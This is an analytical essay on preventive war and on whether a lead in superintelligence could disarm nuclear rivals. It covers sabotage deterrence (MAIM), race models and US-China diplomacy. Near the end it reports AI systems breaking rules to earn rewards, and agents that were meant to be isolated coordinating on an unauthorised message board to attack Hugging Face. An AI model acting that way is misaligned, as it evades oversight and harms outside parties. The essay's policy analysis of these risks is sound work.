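The declining state in this model fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later. It need not fear an attack, and neither side is greedy or mistaken. Fearon thinks this helps to explain the outbreak of war in 1914. German leaders worried about the growth of the Russian army, which would have let Russia push harder in the Balkans and might have broken up Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but no one would have believed it would keep the promise once it was stronger. Fearon adds that the Germans seem to have hoped Russia would back down, so this worry probably made them more willing to risk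 war without being the only cause.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor, quoted by Fearon, thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". Yet the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s, and the Soviet Union did not attack China in 1969. Each was the declining state in its rivalry, but neither could count on a quick victory.

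A rising state can sometimes remove the danger by giving up part of its new strength. In earlier centuries, a European power that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. The Baruch Plan might have done the same if either the United States or the Soviet Union had trusted the other enough to go first.

### Acting on a wrong forecast

A forecast that a rival will soon be stronger has to be fairly reliable to justify a war. Suppose the new weapon in the two-period example might fail, leaving the odds at 0.7. Peace would be worth up to 1.6 in total if the weapon failed and up to 1.1 if it worked. Fighting is worth 1.3, so the declining state should attack only if it thinks the weapon has more than a 60 per cent chance of working.

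Leaders acted on badly wrong forecasts in at least three of the seven cases. France left the Ardennes weakly defended. Britain's fear of bombing helped produce the Munich agreement. The United States sent vulnerable missiles to Europe while it believed the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. In a fourth case, the atomic monopoly, General Groves expected the American lead to last far longer than it did.

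Governments have also been too optimistic about their own attacks. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, list six invasions that the attackers expected to be quick but that turned into years of attrition: Japan against Korea in 1592 and China in 1937, Austria-Hungary against Serbia in 1914, Germany against the Soviet Union in 1941, North Korea against South Korea in 1950, and Iraq against Iran in 1980.

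These examples can't show how often predictions were wrong, because historians write more about disastrous mistakes than about sound predictions. Inskip was right about fighters in 1937, and Eisenhower was right to stay calm about Sputnik. Some famous mistakes may not have been mistakes. Lieber argues in *The New History of World War I and What It Means* that German leaders in 1914 expected a long and bloody war and chose it anyway because they wanted to dominate Europe.

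A forecast can also be right about a weapon but wrong about what will follow. John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union while the United States was still ahead, and he was right that the lead would not last. The Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, but it dissolved in 1991 without the war he had thought inevitable.

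## Whether AI could become such a weapon

The boldest current forecast of a decisive weapon is that the side leading on superintelligence will dominate every side without it, including nuclear powers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues this in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), and Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call it the dominance doctrine in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think a sole owner might gain that kind of power, but they want states to deter one another from trying to become one.

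### From a small lead to a disarmed rival

The argument has four steps:

1. **AI takes over AI research.** Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. On paper that is a million researchers. They note that even a tenfold speed-up overall would fit a decade of progress into a year.
2. **A small lead compounds.** The leader's better AI builds still better AI, and rivals fall further behind.
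3. **The leader turns to weapons and industry.** Aschenbrenner expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, with robot factories to build the results.
4. **The leader disarms its nuclear rivals.** It finds their submarines and missiles, disables them, or shoots down whatever they launch.

The first step has the most evidence. Amadori and colleagues cite tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, showing that the length of the tasks AI could complete by itself doubled about every seven months up to early 2025. But research also involves choosing problems and waiting for experiments, and a million artificial researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting to use them.

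The second step confuses a lead in time with a lead in ability. Suppose two countries' AI follows the same accelerating path, but one country is three months behind. It stays three months behind, although the gap in ability may become enormous as progress speeds up. The delay grows only if the leader has another advantage, such as more chips, and it shrinks if the follower can copy the leader.

A short delay could still matter a great deal. If AI makes military research ten times as fast, each month of lead is worth ten months of research at the old pace.

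| Lead in AI | Worth in ordinary research, if AI speeds it up 10 times | If AI speeds it up 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| 7 months | about 6 years | about 58 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 200 years |

Aschenbrenner treats a technological gap of 20 to 30 years as decisive and says that a lead of only months in AI might be enough. Turning a lead of months into a gap that large would require speeding up technological progress by a factor much nearer to 100 than to 10. He also suggests that the first superintelligent systems could shut down a rival's forces by hacking, before anyone has built new weapons.

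*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether any single advance would be decisive. A country with AI at level 30, for example, might overwhelm one with AI at level 15 but not one with AI at level 29. The leader would therefore need a wide gap, and would have to keep it while rivals tried to steal or sabotage its systems.

### Three borrowed precedents

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But Cortés also needed indigenous allies and smallpox, and the Aztecs could neither copy his weapons in time nor hurt Spain. The United States and China can copy each other's technology and retaliate, so the conquest of Mexico is a poor guide to relations between them.

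Aschenbrenner relies more on the Gulf War, in which he thinks better sensors, guided bombs and stealth were "utterly and completely decisive". Biddle would attribute much of the Coalition's low losses to Iraqi mistakes, though the Coalition would probably have won anyway. The bigger problem with the comparison is that the Coalition had already built its weapons, whereas a country two years ahead in AI would start with a lead in designs and still have to build the weapons. The Coalition also spent more than five months moving its weapons to the Gulf, while Iraq did little to interfere and could not strike the United States.

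Aschenbrenner's third comparison is with the dawn of the atomic age, which he says was the last time one side had this kind of dominance. But the American atomic monopoly did not get the Soviet army out of Eastern Europe. He could answer that the United States had too few bombs and bombers, and that robot factories would solve that problem. They might, but only after a country had built the factories.

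### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Missile submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explained why on the podcast 80,000 Hours (2026). Radar barely penetrates seawater, so searchers depend mainly on sound. Only low-pitched sound travels far, and the sea distorts it. Submarines are also getting quieter as background noise in the oceans increases. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither crew had heard the other submarine.

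AI might help find submarines by combining many weak signals. A steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and a moving submarine may leave a faint wake on the surface that radar satellites can pick up. Underwater drones could carry more sensors to more places.

Pruet and colleagues, writing for OpenAI in February 2026, ask what would happen if AI sped up research on undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made what would have been a century of progress at the old pace. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one first went to sea, sensing technology would be fifty years beyond what planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's service life. Pruet and colleagues suggest this might happen through advances in superconductors, which carry current without resistance. Superconductors make extremely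 sensitive magnetic detectors but must be kept very cold. If AI discovered some that worked at higher temperatures, navies could spread such detectors widely. Nobody had confirmed such a breakthrough when the paper appeared.

In the example, AI speeds up only the detection of submarines. The same AI could also design quieter engines and better decoys, and a rival with its own AI would use it for that. Navies would also have to build the sensors and place them in the water, including in areas the rival patrols.

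There are also cheaper ways to protect submarines and mobile missiles. Winter-Levy mentions jamming the sensors and playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China keep their submarines near home, where they are easier to protect. Fearon relays a suggestion that worried governments could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of an enemy navy. On land, the trucks that carry mobile missiles can hide under nets and bridges and in tunnels.

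Between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was rather good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. The United States never tried to exploit this with a disarming strike, which would also have had to destroy the Soviet missiles on land at the same moment. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, summarises their view as being that even a 95 per cent effective first strike would not change the stakes. Such a strike on China, which has about 600 warheads, would leave it with about 30.

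### Interceptors, command links and small drones

Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to produce thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 as a sign of what is possible, because the defenders stopped about 99 per cent of some 300 drones and missiles. The remaining 1 per cent, about three weapons, would be a catastrophe if they carried nuclear warheads. Many of the 300 were slow drones that took hours to arrive. That October, Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles, and around thirty hit a single air base.

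Cost is a further obstacle. The American Physical Society allows for a tenfold fall in the price of orbiting interceptors, but robot factories would have to make them another hundred times cheaper while the rival's missiles stayed at the same price. That is conceivable only if the rival has no such factories. Fearon adds that a state that no longer trusted its missiles could deliver nuclear weapons by long-range torpedo, or smuggle small devices into the enemy's country in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

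An attack on command networks might be easier. Rodriguez calls hacking perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation, because a bunker 700 metres underground is safe from bombs but still needs communications. The American network has more than 250 separate systems, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point. Having so many systems provides backups but also gives hackers more possible points of entry. Fearon proposes disconnecting the important parts from outside networks and protecting radio messages with strong encryption, combined with printed tables of random codes.

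The last of Aschenbrenner's proposals is to send millions or billions of mouse-sized drones into the enemy's country to sabotage its nuclear forces. Ukraine did something faintly similar in June 2025, when it smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and attacked several air bases, destroying or damaging bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. The operation took about eighteen months to prepare, and the bombers were parked in the open. A small drone would find it much harder to damage a closed silo and would have no obvious way to reach a submarine at sea.

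### What intelligence cannot find out

Exchanges like these can go on for ever, because someone can always imagine an AI that gets round the latest defence. Fearon compares this to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. He tries to set some limits by arguing that even a superintelligence must obey the laws of physics and cannot know what nobody has decided yet. For example, if a general picks a missile's route by tossing a coin in private, no amount of intelligence will reveal the route until the order goes out.

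His main objection is still that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. An AI can master chess or protein structures because it can check its answers. For a nuclear attack it would have only simulations built on assumptions, and the people acting on its advice could not tell whether its forecast was accurate or badly misleading. An attacker could practise against its own submarines, but that would teach it little about an enemy's decoys. Lalwani asked on 80,000 Hours whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

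Fearon reports a stronger claim by Edward Geist, an analyst at RAND, that no computer could solve the problem of "sensor fusion" well enough for a disarming strike. Sensor fusion means working out which signals from different sensors come from the same object. If three sensors each pick up ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the signals, and with twenty objects there are about 6 × 10³⁶. Each decoy increases the number of possible matches, so Geist thinks a defender can make the problem as hard as it likes.

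The argument from computational difficulty is less secure than it sounds. Computers often find good answers to problems that are too hard to solve in the worst case, and many supposed limits on what computers can do quickly are unproved. The argument from missing information is stronger. If a submarine is so quiet that no sensor detects it, a better computer has no data with which to find it.

Geist has also argued that AI may help the side that hides more than the side that searches. It could insert false images into satellite pictures or steer underwater drones that imitate missile submarines. The Modern War Institute essay takes up this idea and concludes that either side's advantage will probably be brief and hard to measure while it lasts. Governments that can't tell how vulnerable they are might hesitate to attack, but they might also build more weapons.

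### One failure that disables many weapons

An attacker's best chance is to disable many weapons at once, for example by cutting them off from their commanders. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) doubt that AI could easily disarm a major nuclear power, but they point out a weakness in the American chain of command. As far as the public knows, only the president can order a nuclear launch, so killing the president could delay retaliation until a successor took over.

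*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a blog essay, explains how an attacker might use the delay. If the command system were down for minutes or hours, the attacker would no longer have to destroy every weapon at once, and missile defences would have to stop only the warheads that survived. If 30 Chinese warheads survived and the defences stopped 90 per cent of them, three would arrive. Few governments would accept that, but defences that could do nothing useful against 600 warheads would have come close to stopping the retaliation.

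This is a better answer to Fearon than a promise of perfect sensors. But the attacker has to be sure it hasn't missed a backup, such as the sealed orders on British submarines. States can also remove the vulnerability such an attack exploits. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States could let more people order a launch, or that governments could build systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. Either change would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

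Countermeasures take time, and a country without advanced AI might not prepare them fast enough. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could undo the nuclear balance for this reason. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* treats nuclear weapons as a way to buy time, which helps only a state that can use the time. It predicts that China will remain safe because it has its own AI industry. Russia has a huge arsenal but little AI, and might slowly become too weak to compete. Smaller nuclear powers would be the most exposed.

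### A technology more like electricity

In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe study a different kind of precedent, general-purpose technologies, which have uses throughout an economy. Their main case is electricity. They find that such technologies change warfare broadly but slowly, and largely by making civilian industry more productive. Armed forces that can draw on a strong industrial base gain the most. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum read them as saying that a country is unlikely to turn an advance in AI into military dominance quickly, because military strength still depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones.

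Many people have adopted AI far faster than earlier generations adopted electricity. Pruet and colleagues estimated that about one person in ten worldwide was using large AI models little more than three years after the release of ChatGPT. Armed forces are slower. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared them to someone offered a feast with their jaw wired shut, unable to use what is available. A sufficiently capable AI might reorganise an army by itself, in which case the history of electricity would be a poor guide to the pace of change. But commanders would have to let it, and the French army of 1940 suggests that even a powerful force may be slow to give up methods that once won a war.

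### The five questions

1. **Could the target block the weapon?** Hacking is the route with the most evidence so far, because states already use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that very damaging cyberattacks had been rare, even in wars that involved the leading cyber powers. AI could help either side, since a defender can use it to find and fix the same flaws that an attacker is looking for. Hendrycks and colleagues think that software with frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, can hold up fairly well. Power and water systems are more exposed, because their software may go unpatched for years or even decades.

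Breakthroughs in codebreaking could also upset deterrence, according to Pruet and colleagues, because an enemy might read a state's messages or send it false ones. Fearon's printed codes would still keep messages secret if they were random and never reused, because their security does not depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve.

2. **How long is the lead time?** It seems to be short. In February 2026 Pruet and colleagues wrote that only a few countries produced the most advanced models, but that many groups were not far behind. Catching up may be easier than leading, because a follower can train its own model on the answers of a better one, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out. They accept that AI might also discover much more efficient ways to train its successors, which could open a wide gap.

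Amadori and colleagues quote a document for investors in which Anthropic predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. It is too early to rule that out, although rivals were still close behind in early 2026.

3. **Could the holder make and deliver enough?** It could copy software almost at once, up to the limit set by its chips and electricity. Interceptors, sensors and drones need factories. Progress in robotics has been slower than in software, so Aschenbrenner's third step is probably further off than his first.

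4. **What has the holder done with the advantage?** Nobody has a decisive one yet. The leading companies sell access to their models, much as Christiano expected inventors to do, and some developers give the models away.

5. **How would the side without it fare?** Nuclear weapons protect nine countries and, less reliably, their allies. For everyone else the fourth step of the argument is unnecessary, since a leader could defeat them without disarming anyone. Goldstein and Salib think that even a nuclear power that fell behind would lose much of its influence abroad. The United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it could hardly threaten nuclear war over the South China Sea.

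### Where AI differs from every earlier case

A spy who steals a finished AI model needs only enough chips to run it, whereas one who steals a bomb design still has to find uranium and build reactors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that no AI company can yet keep out a determined state, so a lead might disappear in a day. They add that the thief must also know how to use and improve the model, and that kind of knowledge was the difficult part of matching German tanks.

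AI is also hard to count, and there may be no clear moment when a country "has" it. American aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by catching radioactive dust on paper filters. The Modern War Institute essay predicts no equivalent signal for superintelligence, and people might take some time to agree that it had arrived. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses everywhere and private companies lead its development. Hatz still finds the comparison worthwhile, partly because it can show why a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI.

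No earlier weapon sped up the invention of other weapons, as AI might. Pisa had five or six years to prepare its defences against cannon, and Britain had the same against bombers. If important new weapons appeared every few months, a defence that took five years to prepare would protect a country against weapons that were long out of date. The defender's research might speed up too, but only if the defender had comparable AI.

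The rapid progress that would make a short lead decisive would also make AI harder to control. Amadori and colleagues observe that the dominance doctrine assumes an AI's owner would stay in control, while others who expect equally rapid progress think the owner would lose control. Earlier weapons such as cannon could kill their crews by accident, but AI might also pursue aims of its own. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that a government that let AI improve itself at full speed would probably lose control of it. By their account, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that leaders in an AI race might accept a more than 10 per cent chance of losing control because those leaders would consider losing to a rival worse.

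## What the belief does to an AI race

Britain made concessions at Munich partly because it feared a bombing campaign that Germany could not yet carry out. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, thinks AI could create a similar danger. In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for peace than how close it is or what it can do. Even if Fearon is right that AI cannot disarm a major nuclear power, a government that thinks otherwise might attack.

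Suppose China's leaders believe that an American company is months away from superintelligence, and that the United States will then be able to dictate to them. An American promise to leave China alone would run into Fearon's commitment problem, because nothing would force the United States to keep the promise once it had superintelligence. China's nuclear weapons don't remove the danger if its leaders expect superintelligence to neutralise them. The leaders would then expect their nuclear threats to be more effective now than later.

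Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to doubt that China would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and governments might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the United States build superintelligence first and then copy it, in which case it would rather spy on American laboratories than destroy them.

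Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. AI companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate it, because bold predictions attract investors.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think fear of a rival's superintelligence could keep the peace. A state that builds one can use it to dominate everyone else, or endanger everyone by losing control of it. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close, and expect this threat to deter states from trying to build one. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after a surprise attack.

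A state trying to sabotage a rival's AI project could begin by spying on it. Hackers or insiders might then secretly corrupt the training data so that the finished AI performs worse than its developers intended. If that failed, the state could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

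MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence only loosely. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state that carries out a MAIM threat strikes first, in peacetime, at an AI project that has not yet hurt anyone. Israel's raids on Iraqi and Syrian reactors are closer precedents, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

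For MAIM to work, a state has to notice a rival's bid in time. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are doing. Vaynman and Volpe, political scientists writing in the same volume as Mueller, argue that civilian and military AI look so alike that inspectors would need access to code and data to tell them apart, which would expose the secrets a government most wants to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies takes only one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone. They also suggest using AI systems as inspectors that would report only whether a site complies, though they admit this is speculative. Each side would also have to trust that the other had not tampered with the inspector.

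The rivals also need a shared idea of what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI research that runs entirely without people, which suggests one possible threshold. But Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of such a process may already be visible, because AI coding agents do so much of the engineering. A company could therefore cross the threshold gradually. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that defining thresholds has no final solution, but answer that states need no treaty, only an understanding that any rival may disable a project it finds unacceptable. That leaves the decision to the most nervous government, and other countries can't be sure of staying below a threshold they don't know.

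Disabling a project may be harder than delaying it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it. But Mueller observes that the American AI industry is large and spread out, so crippling it would take much more than a few small attacks. Stuxnet, the computer worm that Hendrycks and colleagues use as a model, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. A few months' delay could matter in a close race, though the attacker would probably have to keep repeating the sabotage.

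The final requirement is that the conflict stay limited. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain in advance how they would respond to each kind of project, build data centres far from cities, and improve their cyberattacks so that they do not need missiles. They add that training runs often go wrong by themselves, which gives a saboteur cover. This cover may prevent retaliation, but it also weakens deterrence, because a government that mistakes sabotage for a software bug will not know it was attacked. A government may also mistake a bug for sabotage and retaliate.

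Retaliation in kind would not deter a country that was losing the race. Mueller compares such an exchange to giving up a rook to take a queen. The leading country would have to threaten something worse than attacks on data centres, which would make the conflict harder to limit. MAIM is more convincing as a warning that states will be tempted to sabotage one another than as a prediction that the threat of sabotage will keep the peace.

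### Would a faster race be safer?

In the first paper collected by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps says she thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten this period. Once AGI arrives, it might help prevent wars, for example by forecasting how an opponent would interpret a blockade. She expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, so the dangerous period could be long.

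She assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through published test results and estimates of computing power. She accepts that a state might gain by hiding its work, and in a fast, secret race governments could only guess at their rivals' progress. But openness is also dangerous. In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks because it knows exactly how power is about to shift, so proof that a rival was three months from superintelligence could be more dangerous than a vague suspicion.

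Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the danger is speed. In 2025 he predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task that people do on a computer, better and more cheaply. He thought competition was already making companies careless. In 2023 they sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks to test one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if their competitors relaxed theirs.

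Brundage also worries about a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010. Automated weapons on each side could react to one another so quickly that fighting escalates before any leader understands what is happening. The balance in AI might also change within weeks, whereas Cold War governments had years to set up hotlines and learn each other's habits.

Rendall and colleagues identify three risks in a race to superintelligence: the United States might lose, the race might cause a war, or the winner might lose control of the superintelligence. The third risk makes speed hard to defend even for a country sure of winning, because safety research takes time. As evidence of this risk, they cite AI systems that knowingly break rules to earn a reward. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) describes how OpenAI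 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that July. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion from the risk of losing control, arguing that a large American lead would leave time to slow down at the crucial moment and make the technology safe. Rendall and colleagues object that this works only if China does not attack first and the American government is willing to give up part of its lead. Giving up part of a narrow lead would be much harder.

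They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see none of the secrecy of the nuclear arms race and little public sign that Beijing is trying to get there first. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in such a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to develop superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment, but the Chinese government may not share that goal. China might still start racing if it came to believe that the United States already was.

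### Two models of the race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two states in which a disaster would hurt both equally. Let *V* be the value of AGI to the winner, π the chance that it is safe, *D* each side's loss if it is not, and *I* the winner's investment. If the loser gets nothing, the two states can expect:

- going first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
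- waiting while the rival goes first: −(1 − π)*D*

The disaster costs the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. For example, let *V* be 6, *I* be 1 and π be one half:

| Loss from a disaster | Going first | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3 | −5 |
| 100 | −48 | −50 |

Both states would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each would rather build it first than let its rival do so. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the values of *V* at which states build AGI even though they expect to end up worse off. In this example, the region runs from 2 to 12 when the loss from a disaster is 10, and from 2 to 102 when the loss is 100. Nuclear deterrence is different because a state that does not attack can expect to survive, so the worse a war would be, the more reason the state has not to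 start one.

The result depends on the assumption that the rival will go ahead if the first state waits. If waiting might lead the rival to wait too, a worse disaster does deter. Suppose both states get zero if both wait. With a disaster that means a loss of 10, waiting is the better choice if the chance that the rival also waits is above 40 per cent. With a loss of 100, the chance need only be above 4 per cent.

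Tan also shows why people who fear AI may race to build it. If a state thinks it is more careful than its rival, it has an extra reason to go first, and that reason becomes stronger as the possible disaster gets worse. Tan finds similar reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. One of Tan's remedies is for the winner to share the benefits. In the example with a loss of 10, the suicide region disappears once the loser gets about 45 per cent of them, which is a lot to ask of a winner. The other remedy is to make developers pay for the damage they cause.

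Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful. In their model, each state can race, which they assume carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause until the technology is safe. They allow a catastrophe to be much worse than losing the race. The result depends on how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be, how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain both are that anyone can build superintelligence. There are four possible outcomes:

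- Both states pause because they think racing is too dangerous, whatever the other does.
- Both race because they fear losing more than they fear a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause, as in Jervis's Stag Hunt.
- The leader pauses, and the state behind races to catch up.

A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller or when states are less certain that superintelligence is possible. A state that was certain to win the race would still gain, on average, from taking a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe unless it thought the catastrophe would be nearly six times as bad as winning would be good. A government that expected a catastrophe to kill its whole population would presumably think it far worse than that.

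The two models differ mainly on whether stopping can reduce the danger. Tan describes a race already under way against a rival that will not stop. Roussel and colleagues allow both sides to stop, but mostly don't address how either could check that the other had stopped. Their case for a pause is therefore weakest on verification, the problem that helped to defeat the Baruch Plan.

Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to become more attractive as more people fear losing control of AI. Tan predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. The Hugging Face attack is an early and rather weak test of both predictions. AI companies kept releasing stronger models afterwards, as Tan would expect, but within a few months the American and Chinese governments also agreed to talk about AI.

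### Promising restraint

A country in the lead could try to convince others that it would not use superintelligence to conquer or overthrow them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this and identifies two reasons a rival might doubt such assurances. Penalties that seem severe today might not deter a country that dominated the world, and the country's leaders or their intentions might change.

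A public promise puts a government's reputation at risk, but a dominant power might not care about its reputation, and voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy. Spending money doesn't prove good faith either, because an aggressive government would pay as much as a peaceful one. It has even more to gain if its rivals hold off until it is strong enough to attack them.

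A more promising option is a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word. For example, it could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked someone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest admit that nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and that a country with superintelligence might take them back by force. The arrangement would also make the chips easier to sabotage. As Mueller points out, a country cannot protect its AI industry from attack as fully as possible while also keeping it vulnerable to reassure a rival.

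The United States could also train its AI systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. But developers cannot yet make such refusals reliable, and China would have trouble checking that the United States had no secret system without the restriction. Another proposal is to build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, which would require technology that does not exist. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, but the law would have to cover short operations. One past bill covered only combat operations that lasted more than a week, and an AI-enabled first strike might be over much sooner.

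Patell and Guest point out that a promise need not be fully convincing to prevent a war. A rival may doubt that AI can bring dominance, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other states. If China gave each of these a one-in-two chance, assuming the earlier ones came true, it would see a one-in-eight risk to its survival. If a promise lowered the last chance to one in five, the overall risk would fall to one in twenty. That might be enough to make war look like the worse choice, particularly if China expected to catch up within a few years.

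### Talks between governments and limits for laboratories

In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). The channel could help if a training run failed for no clear reason and one side suspected sabotage, although the other side might not tell the truth.

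Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. In *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, Voice of America (November 2026) found no mention of this in any written statement released after the talks.

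Human control over weapons could reduce the risk of the flash war that Brundage describes, but it would not settle who may build superintelligence or how the other side may respond. Intentions can also change quickly, as Patell and Guest warn. Two months before the Shenzhen meeting, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*).

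On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each limit, and the limits would change over time. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that they suggest measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If other laboratories agreed, each could be careful without falling behind, which would relieve the pressure that worries Brundage. Chinese laboratories would have to take part too, or the American ones would have a reason to abandon the limits.

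The proposal would also supply a threshold that everyone can state in advance, which MAIM lacks. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures on 4 December and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026), Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A rival government would have little reason to trust a limit that a laboratory could appear to respect while its AI became much more powerful.
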